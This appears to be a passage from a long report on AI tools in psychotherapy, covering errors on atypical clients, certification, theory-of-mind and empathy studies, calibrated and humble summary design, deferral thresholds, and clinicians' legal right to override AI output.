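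If a patient says that aliens have chosen him for a mission, the model would need to do more than detect that the claim is false. A clinician may acknowledge his feelings without endorsing the belief, gently challenge it, or redirect the conversation. Garcia and colleagues hold that any of these can be right, depending on the patient's state and the strength of the therapeutic alliance. Playing along with the delusion is generally harmful.

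They then consider fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised examples, such as therapy transcripts from people with a particular diagnosis. They accept that this could work for "typically atypical" patients, whose symptoms follow a well-studied pattern. But by one count they cite, major depression alone can involve up to 227 combinations of symptoms. Some patients are also "atypically atypical", with symptoms or circumstances that are rare even in specialised data. They imagine an anxious and sometimes paranoid patient who fears running out of medication in a snowstorm while the partner who usually calms them is stranded at work. A chatbot that suggests calling the partner may only remind the patient how alone they are.

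The snowstorm example is partly a problem of missing information, though. A model that knew about the storm, the partner and the medication might well give a sensible answer. Garcia and colleagues consider supplying such facts by continuously tracking a patient's location, phone use and body signals, but they warn that this threatens privacy and could distress someone who already feels watched. They conclude that developers can reduce the problem of atypicality but not eliminate it.

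When only a clinician sees the output, the client cannot misinterpret it. But the model still processes the client's words as if a typical speaker had said them, and the clinician can correct the result only if she notices that something is wrong.

### Can software tell that a case is unusual?

The claim that errors come without warning is partly a claim about design. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave classifiers a way to measure how unusual an input is. For an input *x* and possible categories *y*, they defined its atypicality as

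*a*(*x*) = −log (the largest value of P(*x* | *y*) over all *y*)

The software estimates how probable the input would be among known cases of each category and keeps the highest of these probabilities. The score rises by about 2.3 each time this probability falls tenfold. An input that fits none of the categories well gets a high score and is atypical.

Their experiments on image and text classifiers support this concern. Among predictions made with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. They also proved that this happens in a simplified version of logistic regression, the method behind many risk scores, and that small training sets make it worse. If clinical tools behave the same way, an estimated risk of 80% is less trustworthy for an unusual client than for a typical one.

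But the same work suggests that a tool could warn the clinician. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' confidence for atypicality, calibration improved. A skin-lesion classifier also performed better across skin tones, even though it had no skin-tone labels. A risk tool could use an atypicality score to flag a client who is unlike the people in its training data.

This would not catch every unusual client, because familiar words can have an unusual meaning. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of case with 100 multiple-choice questions. Many suggested a familiar answer and then included a fact that ruled it out. One described a patient on blood thinners, which normally suggests a brain bleed, but the patient had no brain. About half of the questions included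 an option to seek more information.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. Each model answered every question 15 times, with trivial changes to the patient's age, and the consistency of its answers was used to measure its confidence. The leading models were overconfident, since they gave consistent answers more often than correct ones.

The physicians also made mistakes. On the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, they averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. The comparison favors the model because the researchers chose those questions for the physicians' errors, but it still suggests that a person and a model can get different cases wrong, which is a reason to use both. Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to expose weaknesses in models, included no psychiatry, and tested models available by December 2024. The models' scores show that the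 problem was real in medicine, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would misjudge a therapy client.

### Dynamic Contextual Certification

Because Garcia and colleagues think the problem will persist, they propose to manage it through staged approval, which they call Dynamic Contextual Certification. A certifier would never declare a system safe in general. It would approve a particular use for a particular group of patients under particular supervision, in four phases:

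1. *Pilot context evaluation.* Clinicians try the system in a low-risk setting under close supervision, such as cognitive behavioural therapy support for mild depression or anxiety. They log conversations and collect feedback to find out where it fails as well as whether it is safe.
2. *Targeted expansion trials.* They test it with a neighbouring group, for example moving from chronic depression to depression with anxiety. Success with mild anxiety does not justify using it for acute panic or psychosis.
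3. *Conditional general use.* Wider use begins, but only for the combinations of use and context that have passed. Records allow investigators to reconstruct failures, as a flight recorder does after a crash.
4. *Continuous monitoring and revision.* A substantial model update, a new group of patients or a newly discovered risk triggers another evaluation. The certifier can withdraw approval, just as a drug can lose an approved use.

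A clinic could apply the scheme to software that summarizes sessions. It might begin with clients who have mild anxiety, compare the summaries with recordings, and run a separate trial before using the software with bereaved clients. If the software performed poorly with one group, the clinic would limit its use with that group, even if its average accuracy was high.

The scheme sets no maximum error rate and does not settle who should certify a system. Garcia and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to evaluate and repair a model after a failure, since its internal workings are hard to interpret. Frequent updates could also make certification very slow, and approval for a group cannot guarantee safety for the "atypically atypical" patient, who is unlike most of the group. Garcia and colleagues answer the charge of excessive caution by arguing that precautions should depend on how severe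 a harm is as well as how likely it is. That seems right for suicide risk, but it justifies much less testing for software that books appointments.

### Having something at stake

Cooper and colleagues base the relationship argument on the claim that empathy, attachment and a cooperative moral sense came from biological and cultural evolution and mature through a lifetime of real relationships. A model has only approximations of those experiences. It could receive every word a client has ever spoken and "still have nothing at stake in what happens next". They regard this difference between psychologist and model as a condition that makes therapy possible.

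They also distinguish two ways of putting a case together. "Abstract synthesis" combines symbols that represent a client, such as words in a record. "Concrete synthesis" takes place within a particular relationship between people who are physically present. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* makes a related argument based on recognition, which it treats as more basic than empathy. It concludes that chatbots are not empathetic at all, however highly people rate their answers.

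Some useful understanding of a client probably doesn't require a relationship with him, since supervisors regularly give good advice about clients they have never met. Cooper and colleagues could answer that a supervisor learns about the client through a therapist who has a relationship with him. But decision support also reaches the client through a therapist, so their argument is a strong objection to replacing her but only a weak one to giving her a tool.

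Having something at stake can also distort judgement. A clinician who fears being blamed for a death may see danger where there is little. Her stake gives her a reason to take care, but someone would have to measure separately whether she judges the client correctly.

### Tests of empathy and of inferring mental states

Cooper and colleagues argue that AI systems lack a robust theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to oneself and others. This part of their argument can be tested. In a classic test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. A person with a theory of mind knows that the character will look for the object where they left it.

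Older models already did well on some of these tests. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with adults on new handwritten questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. GPT-4 reached adult level overall and did better than adults on questions with six levels of nesting. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study in which GPT-4 matched people on tests of false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language.

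According to the same overview, models that pass a standard test sometimes fail a reworded one. Models often failed a version in which the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside. Researchers attribute many such errors to poor knowledge of the physical world, which is different from being unable to represent beliefs. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should rule out simpler explanations for success, such as learned associations, as they do when testing animals.

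*CogToM* (2026) tested newer models more broadly, using over 8,000 items from 46 types of task on 22 models, including GPT-5.1. Performance varied considerably, and weaknesses persisted in particular areas. The claim that AI lacks a *robust* theory of mind is therefore defensible, but it describes the models tested so far and may not hold for later ones.

A model with a perfect score on theory-of-mind tests could still lack the information it needs to understand a client. A test story normally includes everything the model needs to infer what a character believes, whereas a client may leave out the most important fact or not know it.

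Models also do well in studies of empathy. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, of which 13 reported significantly higher empathy ratings for AI. It pooled the 13 studies that had usable data, all on ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found a difference of 0.87 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60) in favour of communication that involved AI, though results varied widely between studies.

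These differences are large, but they concern how written replies come across. The studies in the larger review relied on text and on raters standing in for patients. Anvari and Wehbe (2026), in *Prioritizing Therapeutic Alignment Over Simulated Artificial Intelligence Empathy*, attribute much of the models' success to linguistic style. They accept that models can recognise and label emotions, but warn that a model trained to be agreeable may validate a belief that a therapist should challenge. A warm style hardly matters in software that only summarises sessions. The clinician needs to know whether the summary is right about the client, and empathy ratings do not measure that.

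Better models will weaken the access argument where someone can record the missing evidence with the client's consent. They will also make fewer errors about atypical clients, though some clients will always be unlike anyone in the training data. The relationship argument's claim about theory of mind would no longer hold, but its claim about stakes still would, because that claim does not depend on how well models perform.

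### The bereaved client's summary

The bereaved woman said that her dead mother speaks to her at night, and the software wrote "possible psychosis". Her words could describe a dream, a comforting memory, a religious experience or a voice that frightens her. The clinician saw whether she smiled or looked afraid, and may know whether she talked this way before the death. The transcript contains neither fact unless somebody mentioned it. A better model with the same transcript could list the possibilities but would have no good basis for choosing among them.

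The label may also be an error of atypicality. The chatbot in the cartel example treats a delusion as an ordinary statement of fact, whereas the software here may have treated an ordinary expression of grief as a symptom. Fine-tuning on psychiatric records could make this error more likely if most people in those records who heard voices had a psychotic disorder. An atypicality score might not catch it, because the sentence would look like a common example of the wrong category.

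Neither problem explains why the summary left out her remark about being a burden to her children. The remark was in the transcript, and any clinician considering suicide risk would see its importance. Plain omissions like this were frequent in the Berlin test, and a better model could well avoid them.

The relationship matters when the clinician follows up, because the woman may explain what she meant by "burden" only to someone she trusts, and the clinician knows her well enough to ask with care. The summary could still steer that conversation. Cooper and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI scribes may overemphasise symptoms and record too little about what the therapist did, and they worry that clinicians who reread such notes will come to see the case the same way. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that language models can carry an early mistake into later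 notes. "Possible psychosis" in March could become "history of psychosis" by June, although nobody made the diagnosis. Neither source shows how often these problems occur.

### Why review does not depend on machine understanding

A clinic can require someone to check a model's output without first deciding whether the model understands anything. Laboratories recheck surprising results from blood analysers, which nobody thinks have any understanding, and supervisors review the notes of trainees, who plainly do understand people. They check because errors occur, some errors are serious, and a second person may have the knowledge to catch them.

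Several contributors to the American Academy's collection would judge AI by comparing it with human care. Barron would compare how the software and people do the same clinical task. Hank Greely objects to demanding perfection from AI, because he thinks the relevant question is whether care is better or worse with a human involved. Levenson would compare how often terrible events occur with AI and with human therapists, and he thinks clients might one day insist that a therapist use AI as a second check. The essays give no error rates for psychotherapists, so nobody could make these comparisons from them alone.

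Under this approach, the amount of review can change with the evidence. If summaries proved more accurate than clinicians' own notes, a clinic could reasonably stop checking every line about a client's family history. It would still have reason to ask the clinician about "possible psychosis", because she was in the room and may know something the software could not record.

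## Epistemic humility: how a system should present what it does not know

A clinician who finds "possible psychosis" in the draft summary for a bereaved woman can ask her about it, overlook it or sign it into the record. The clinician's choice depends partly on how the software presents its guess. Epistemic humility means treating a judgement as limited and open to revision, and giving weight to what the client and the context add to it. McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, argue that clinicians who use AI need this humility, and their argument also bears on how developers design the screen.

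### The client's account as evidence

McCradden and colleagues describe humility both as a disposition clinicians should cultivate and as a property of claims. A humble clinician treats her decisions as tentative and revises them as she learns more. She balances scientific evidence, her own professional judgement and what the patient knows from living with the condition. Whether a claim is humble depends on how well it reflects the quality of its evidence. Developers can't make a clinician humble, but they can control how their software words its claims.

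In this account, the patient's testimony counts as evidence, and the clinician has to seek it out because many patients do not feel able to speak up. McCradden and colleagues use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "testimonial injustice" for taking a speaker less seriously than she deserves. People with mental illness already face this because others assume they are unreliable, and a risk score can give a clinician one more reason to discount what they say.

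Three invented cases illustrate the danger. In one, a patient asks a psychiatric emergency department for help with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model predicts a low chance of acute need, based on an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer the patient back to outpatient care. In another, a physician refuses to give a woman opioids after surgery because a model rates her at high risk of addiction, even though she has managed chronic pain with them for over a decade. In the third, an app picks up a patient's social media post about jumping off the balcony, written after a tough day of watching the news. Although he tells his psychiatrist that he isn't suicidal, she applies for a mandatory hospital evaluation.

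A humble clinician would accept that the first patient's distress is real and, if the emergency department had the resources, admit the patient despite the prediction. Otherwise, humility would still allow her to keep the outpatient referral but add follow-up calls, adjust medication and speed up the appointment. McCradden and colleagues rule out accepting the prediction without asking why it differs so much from the patient's own account.

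The balcony case is harder than McCradden and colleagues allow. Some people who intend to kill themselves deny it, so a psychiatrist who accepted every denial would miss some of them. McCradden and colleagues treat testimony as authoritative only "in certain respects" and don't say which. A workable reading is that the post and the denial are both evidence, and the psychiatrist should find out what he meant before she resorts to compulsion. They explain what she should consider, but not how much weight to give each part.

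They also say they are not ranking human judgement above AI, and they accept that AI might reduce racial bias in diagnosis. A clinician who dismisses a flag because she is sure she knows her client shows no more humility than one who accepts every flag.

### Calibration, disclaimers, hedges and explanations

Developers can provide several things that resemble humility without achieving it. The most valuable is calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still mislead staff about a patient in the emergency department. Suppose it gives her a 10% chance of acute need, and 10% of patients with similar records do have such a need. The figure is right for that group, but she has just described suicidal thoughts, which the model gave little weight. Among patients who say what she said, the proportion with acute need may be far higher.

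Even a perfectly reliable prediction is only part of the answer to a clinical question. McCradden and colleagues cite clinicians who thought that predicting which patients would stop taking an antidepressant could be very useful, but would cover only some of what they consider before prescribing one.

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" applies to every output, so it doesn't help a clinician decide which ones to check. Hedged wording is slightly more useful because it can vary from case to case. But a hedged label such as "possible psychosis" still turns a grieving woman's remark into a diagnostic category, and the clinician can't tell from "possible" whether the chance is 5% or 60%.

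Explanations show which inputs influenced a prediction. McCradden and colleagues report that current methods offer no reliable way to know whether an explanation applies to a particular patient or describes how the model works in general. Some explanations are easy to check. If software diagnoses a collapsed lung and highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see the mistake at once. But if software attributes a high suicide risk to "history of suicidality", the explanation sounds plausible whether or not that history matters now.

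They would rather justify a tool the way doctors justify a drug whose mechanism is poorly understood, by testing it in a relevant group of patients. A clinician seeking consent would tell the patient how researchers evaluated the tool and how she is using its prediction. This is a better basis for trust than a list of influential inputs, but many current tools have not been evaluated this way.

### Design features

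Six features would put these ideas into a clinician's software:

- *A stated scope.* The output lists what the software worked from, what it lacked and which clients its developers tested it on.
- *Visible draft status.* A label marks the text as a suggestion until a clinician accepts it.
- *Links to sources.* Each claim opens the passage, questionnaire answer or diary entry behind it.
- *Descriptive wording.* The draft records what the client said or did and leaves the diagnosis to the clinician.
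- *Alternative readings.* Where words have several plausible meanings, the draft lists them.
- *Deferral.* The software withholds a suggestion when the chance of error is too high, and tells the clinician that it has done so.

Clinicians can easily misread what a displayed probability refers to. A Danish model discussed below was trained on the treatments that a clinic's psychologists had chosen for past clients. If it gives depression treatment a 70% probability, there is roughly a 70% chance that those psychologists would choose that treatment, but a clinician could mistake this for a 70% chance that the treatment will work.

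### When to withhold a suggestion

A simple rule for deferral compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that a suggestion is right, *r* the cost of having a clinician review the case without it, and *e* the cost of acting on a wrong suggestion. If the software shows the suggestion and the clinician accepts it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *e*. If the software withholds it, the cost is *r*. Showing it is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *e* is less than *r*, which gives

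*p* > 1 − *r*/*e*

If a review counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 20, the confidence threshold for showing a suggestion is 1 − 1/20, or 95%. At 90% confidence, the software withholds the suggestion because the expected loss from error is 0.10 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from a review. At 97%, the expected loss is 0.6, so the software shows it. If an error is no worse than a review, as may be true of a suggested breathing exercise, the software can show almost everything.

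The rule unrealistically assumes that the clinician accepts every suggestion she sees and is always right when she works alone, but a service can adjust the penalties to account for this. If she would catch half of the wrong suggestions, the penalty for an error falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold from 95% to 90%. If she gets 3% of cases wrong herself, the penalty for withholding rises to 1 + 0.03 × 20 = 1.6, and the original threshold falls to 92%. Laws that require review and approval raise the threshold, because she has to do some of the review in either case and only the extra work caused by withholding counts. If that extra work is 0.5, the original threshold rises to 97.5%.

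This rule suits conclusions but would be dangerous for warnings. No clinic would want software to hide a suicide flag because the model was only 90% sure, since a missed warning is worse than a false alarm. Warnings need a low threshold, such as the 10% in the earlier example. Software can apply both thresholds to the same session by withholding a diagnosis but still showing the clinician the words that prompted it.

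### Source links in TheraTrack

TheraTrack, which summarises clients' homework for therapists, has several of these features. Each claim in its summaries links to the client's original entry. When a therapist types a question, the answer shows the relevant raw data first, then the AI's explanation. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* interviewed 14 therapists after each had spent 15 to 20 minutes with a simulated client's data.

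Eleven of the 14 therapists strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload. One worried about the assumptions the AI might make, and said that being able to ask what information they were based on, and then decide whether she agreed, built her trust. Another noticed that a summary could differ from her own impression without either being wrong, so she had to work out why they differed. This is close to the attitude McCradden and colleagues want, and it takes time. The therapists also valued summaries that did not make definitive judgements or suggest next steps unasked.

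The links reassured some therapists too much. Participants found it hard to imagine that TheraTrack could make things up because they could see the data behind each statement. But a link helps only those who follow it, and the summary may still omit something important or give too much weight to one striking entry. The researchers concluded that therapists were often confident in their own oversight rather than in the model. The simulated case also had complete data, so participants may never have faced the sparse or contradictory entries that real clients produce.

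Experience seemed to affect how therapists used the tool. Those with less practice liked the summaries as a second opinion. One of them feared that beginners would defer to a tidy summary and leave no room for the client's experience. She had recently met a master's student who believed whatever the book said. Another therapist, in her first year of practice, wanted the full summary at first and only the highlights once she was used to the system. If that is common, clinicians will see less supporting detail as they become more inclined to trust the tool.

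### Visible uncertainty at a Danish clinic

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied a display of numerical uncertainty. They interviewed five psychologists from a nine-person screening team at a Danish online cognitive behavioural therapy clinic. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to choose between treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and a specific phobia. The model is a small neural network, not a language model.

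For each client, the software runs the model 100 times, each time switching off a random 5% of the model's units. The more closely the 100 answers agree, the more certain the prediction is. The screen shows the answers for each treatment as a violin plot, a shape that is widest where most of the answers fall. Two charts below the plot list the inputs that favour a treatment and those that count against it.

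The psychologists kept confusing the words "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the plots correctly. One said that the probability itself hardly mattered and that the team should review any case where the shapes overlapped too much, which is in effect a deferral rule. The charts also helped psychologists notice information they had missed. One fictional client feared heights but scored low on every questionnaire, and several psychologists overlooked his answer that he had a phobia until the software listed it as the main reason for its prediction.

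All five thought the model was seriously limited because it ignored what applicants wrote in their own words. One explained that an applicant's scores can indicate clear-cut depression while her text shows that she is applying for the wrong treatment. This practical example supports McCradden and colleagues' view of testimony, since the clinic would waste an applicant's time by interviewing her about something she had already written.

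The psychologists trusted the model only for screening. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview but not make a diagnosis, and one objected to letting it turn anyone away. They also wanted it to take suicide risk into account. One participant said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me," but added that both participant and model might be wrong. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

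The interviewees formed these opinions without seeing any accuracy figures. In earlier testing, the model had matched the clinic's choice of treatment for 79% of clients, averaged across the four treatments. The study therefore shows that a good display can make clinicians comfortable before they know how often the model is right, which is useful to designers but also a little worrying.

Because plots take time to read, Kelly and colleagues suggest replacing them with a traffic light based on *conformal prediction*. This method lists enough answers to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. One treatment on the list would give a green light, several would give amber, and none would give red. With an amber light, the clinician would also see which treatments remained. The chosen rate is guaranteed only on average, across clients like those used to set up the method,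 so an unusual client gets much less protection.

### SilverCloud's forecasts and the trial that followed

An earlier project reached similar conclusions about display. *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health* (Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues, 2022) describes a forecast designed for SilverCloud, an online therapy platform whose clients work through material with occasional help from a trained supporter. Some of the researchers worked for the company. The forecast estimated whether a client's depression or anxiety scores would improve reliably by the end of treatment. The researchers showed mock-ups to 13 supporters in an English health service and told them the forecast was about 87% accurate.

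Supporters found text labels such as "likely" and "very likely" too vague on their own. Percentages seemed too precise to one supporter, who expected to get hung up on the difference between 95% and 98%. Another felt that a dial with a red "NO" signalled failure too strongly. The final design used five boxes running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", shaded from grey to green, with percentages available in a drop-down menu.

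Thieme and colleagues also withheld some forecasts the model could make. The software showed none until the client had completed three sets of questionnaires. It also showed none for clients whose starting score was already below the clinical cut-off or too low to fall by the required amount, since a forecast of "no improvement" would look alarming but mean little. Unlike the cost rule, these conditions are fixed in advance and don't depend on the model's confidence in each case.

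Deferring forecasts meant that they came too late for some clients, since those at risk of dropping out often do so in the first two or three weeks. Thieme and colleagues also describe nurses who used an AI system to detect diabetic eye disease and grew frustrated when it rejected retina images they could read themselves.

This work predates the spread of language models that summarise sessions, so much of it is dated, but the forecast was later tested in a randomised trial. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, the trial randomly assigned supporters at one service in Berkshire either to see the forecasts or to practise as usual. SilverCloud says it revised its training materials beforehand, partly to discourage over-reliance on a model that can be wrong.

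*Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback* (2024) reports the results of the trial, which involved 51 therapists and 2,394 clients and found no overall difference between the two groups. Therapists found the tool acceptable, and their clients used the platform more. The only clinical benefit was among clients who were not on track, who were more likely to achieve a reliable improvement in depression. This finding is plausible because the warnings are meant to help these clients, but it needs repeating because it came from one subgroup and one of two scales. The trial compared forecasts with no forecasts, so it can't show whether the cautious presentation made any difference.

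### Can a language model state its own confidence?

The Danish and SilverCloud displays both used models that produce a probability for each possible outcome. Most software that drafts session notes uses a language model, and a clinic that wants a confidence figure may ask the model for one. The model produces "90%" the same way it produces the rest of its output, by generating likely text, so there is no guarantee that nine in ten statements it labels "90%" are true.

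The available evidence gives little reason to assume that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The leading models in Kim and colleagues' medical test, all now old, were overconfident. But the test inferred confidence from how consistently a model repeated its answer, so it doesn't show whether a percentage the model gives for its own confidence would be more or less reliable.

A poorly calibrated figure undermines the deferral rule. Suppose software shows every suggestion it rates as 96% likely to be right, but only 80% of them are. If an error counts as a loss of 20 and a review as a loss of 1, showing each suggestion has an expected loss of 4, so the rule makes matters worse while appearing cautious. A clinic could check for this by collecting a few hundred suggestions with similar stated confidence and having clinicians judge them without seeing the figure. If the figures proved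 inaccurate, the clinic could recalibrate them or stop displaying them. The other five features would still work, since a link to a transcript doesn't need a probability.

### Hedges that clinicians ignore

Clinicians may overlook a qualifier such as "possible" when they act on an output. Several SilverCloud supporters said they would treat the forecast as one piece of information among many. Another said they would trust it over intuition unless they had a really good reason not to, and some feared that busy colleagues would use it as a shortcut. McCradden and colleagues cite emerging evidence that a wrong output can lead clinicians to abandon a correct initial judgement. Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust in AI, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect.

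None of the three interface studies compared a humble display with a blunt one, so they can't show that humility changes what clinicians do. They mostly record what people said after an hour or so with a prototype. A better test would give two groups of clinicians the same drafts, worded humbly for one group and bluntly for the other, with some deliberate errors, and count how many errors each group caught. Until someone does this for therapy notes, the case for humble wording is mainly that it is more accurate. For example, "possible psychosis" may be wrong even when "She said that her mother speaks to her at night" is true.

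Software can also be so cautious that it is useless. If every sentence carries a warning, clinicians cannot tell which ones to doubt, and a tool that defers on nine cases in ten leaves nearly all the work to them. The SilverCloud supporters wanted something they could understand at a glance. One complained that even a plain forecast, such as a 63% chance of improvement, would not tell her what to do.

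A system should hedge selectively. Family history that the client stated plainly needs a link but no hedge, while a remark that could change a diagnosis or a risk assessment deserves more space. A vendor should report both how often its software defers and how often it is right when it doesn't, because the vendor can improve either figure by worsening the other.

### The bereaved client's summary, rewritten

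A humble version of the woman's summary might read as follows, with times that link to the transcript:

> This draft is for the clinician to check. It is based only on the transcript of this session, without tone of voice, facial expression or earlier notes. The client said that she is a burden to her children (31:05). The transcript contains no question about suicidal thoughts after this remark. She also said that her mother, who has died, speaks to her at night (14:20). She did not say whether she is awake at the time, how she feels about it or when it began. She could mean a dream, a comforting memory, a religious experience or a voice she hears while awake. This draft includes no suggested diagnosis.

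The remark about being a burden comes first because it may bear on her safety. The draft gives no probabilities for the four readings because the transcript offers no good basis for them. It leaves open the possibility of psychosis without putting the word in her record, and it shows the clinician which questions remain.

This version is much longer than "possible psychosis", and a whole session written this way would be unreadable. It also depends on the software detecting the remark about being a burden, which the original summary left out. Humble wording cannot fix an omission, and source links let the clinician check only the claims in the draft. TheraTrack's developers suggest showing how much evidence supports each broad claim and flagging missing data. A designer could also shade every part of the transcript that no sentence in the summary cites. The clinician could then skim the shaded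 text before signing, which in this session would include the remark about being a burden.

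## Override rights: what makes the power to reject AI advice real

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or change an AI output, including by adding something the software left out. The bereaved woman's clinician makes two overrides to the original draft of the summary. She replaces "possible psychosis" with what the woman said about her mother, and she adds the remark about being a burden after finding it in the transcript.

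In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) treat accepting, overriding and deferring as mutually exclusive actions that together cover any response to AI advice. A clinician who accepts uses the output as it stands, while one who defers postpones the decision, perhaps to question the client further or consult a colleague. Choosing only one action works for a single severity score but not for a page of notes. This clinician might accept the family history, override the diagnosis and defer any conclusion about the mother's voice until the next session, so she needs to be able to choose line by line.

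An override right protects clinicians who reject an AI tool's output. A clinic can impose a duty to review and approve output without granting this right, for example by requiring a signature on every draft and reprimanding anyone who withholds one. Switching a tool off is cruder than overriding it because it removes the good output along with the bad. A client's right to refuse concerns whether the clinician uses the software at all.

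### Five conditions for a real right

A clinician can use an override right only if she has authority to reject the output, access to the source material, enough time, no penalty for disagreeing, and software whose output has no effect until someone acts. If any of these is missing, the "reject" button may be of little use.

Senator Ed Markey told a Senate committee that some nurses cannot override decision software without a superior's permission, MeriTalk reports. Requiring permission can be reasonable, since trainee therapists need a supervisor's agreement for many decisions. It becomes a problem when clinicians need permission to reject the software's advice but not to accept it, because the advice then effectively has more authority than their judgment.

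Without the transcript, the bereaved woman's clinician could still delete "possible psychosis", but she could restore the remark about being a burden only if she remembered it. To protect privacy as well, a clinic could keep each transcript only until the clinician signs the note. The clinician also needs enough expertise to recognise an error. Gabriel Cline, a Missouri psychologist, told ASPPB about an AI system that repeatedly produced incorrect test results, which he might have accepted had he lacked professional knowledge.

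Time is a harder problem. At 130 words a minute, a 50-minute session produces about 6,500 words, which take nearly half an hour to read. A clinician with ten minutes between clients cannot check a draft against the full transcript, so she depends on links to the relevant passages. Lack of time doesn't always make people more likely to accept advice, though. Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which physicians under heavy mental load were more likely to reject algorithmic advice, sometimes to their patients' detriment.

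A clinic can subtly penalize therapists for rejecting AI advice even when it allows them to do so. Suppose it audits every rejected risk score but no accepted ones. If an audit takes ten minutes, a therapist who rejects six scores a week spends an hour more on audits than a colleague who accepts every score. Auditing a random sample of both rejections and acceptances would be fairer and would also catch wrong acceptances.

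Hospital nurses report pressures of this kind. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes a survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research in August 2026. Only 38% felt safe overriding AI, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said managers used AI-derived data for performance reviews or coaching. A third were less willing to report a near miss. The survey did not include therapists, and many therapists work alone with no manager watching a dashboard.

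Finally, a clinician cannot prevent a decision that has already taken effect. In a July 2026 complaint to state and federal authorities, the National Union of Healthcare Workers alleged that an algorithm at Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare provider, recommended levels of care for people seeking mental health services without a licensed clinician's oversight, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. Kaiser's spokesperson did not address the complaint but said that clinicians make its care decisions. If software does assign care before any clinician acts, a clinician who disagrees can only try to undo the decision.

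### Laws to protect clinicians who disagree

Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal tried to write several of these conditions into federal law. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require employers to let health professionals override AI "in a timely manner" and train them to do so. It would also bar employers from responding to a proper override with dismissal, a bad performance review, a retaliatory investigation or a more burdensome schedule. Fines for retaliation could reach $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat offences.

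The bill defines an override as a decision "contrary to" an AI output. Deleting "possible psychosis" fits that definition, but restoring the remark about being a burden may not, because it contradicts nothing in the draft. For session notes, the definition should also cover additions. The bill appears to have made no progress since its introduction, judging by LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025).

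California came closer with AB 2575, which would have protected workers who relied on AI as well as those who overrode it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a concern raised at an April committee meeting that the protection went too far and placed all accountability on the employer. Legislators then specified that workers still had to meet the standard of care, and limited the ban on retaliation to cases "based solely on" the override or reliance.

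A hospital coalition opposed the bill, arguing in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that providers use AI to assist with care, not to make care decisions. That argument doesn't address the concern about retaliation, because a manager can penalise a nurse for ignoring a tool that officially only assists her.

Newsom vetoed this bill too. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and said the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. The standard would probably have protected few people, since an employer can usually find another reason for discipline, such as late paperwork. The lack of expertise seems easier to fix, because the commissioner could consult the relevant licensing board.

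Two California laws offer weaker protection. From January 2027, AB 1979 requires clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent judgement when AI informs care, as Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains. A clinic that punished every rejection might struggle to show it had done so, but the duty is much vaguer than a ban on retaliation. From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from disciplining workers based on software output alone, according to Holland & Knight. If that law covers a dashboard that scores therapists by how often they reject AI advice, a poor score could prompt an inquiry but not justify dismissal without other evidence.

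### Interface choices and their cost

Software can wait to show its advice until the clinician has recorded her own view, which preserves a judgement that the software has not influenced. This is easy with session summaries, because the clinician has just heard the client and can write two lines before opening the draft. It makes less sense for an intake brief, which is meant to inform her before she meets the client. Trials of clinicians' reliance on AI can test whether this order improves decisions.

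Designers can also make an override slower. A *soft stop* adds a click or a short justification but lets the clinician continue. A *hard stop* blocks her until she meets a condition, such as getting a supervisor's agreement. Cenacchi and colleagues warn that hard stops disrupt work and often lead to unsafe workarounds. An edit history saves each version of a note without extra work for her.

The table uses invented figures for a clinician with 25 sessions a week who rejects or changes three lines in each draft.

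| Design | Assumed effort | Time per week | What it adds to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's own view first | 1 minute per session | 25 minutes | Her judgement before she saw the draft |
| Soft stop | 2 seconds per override | 2.5 minutes | Confirmation that she meant it |
| Reason from a menu | 4 seconds per override | 5 minutes | A rough category |
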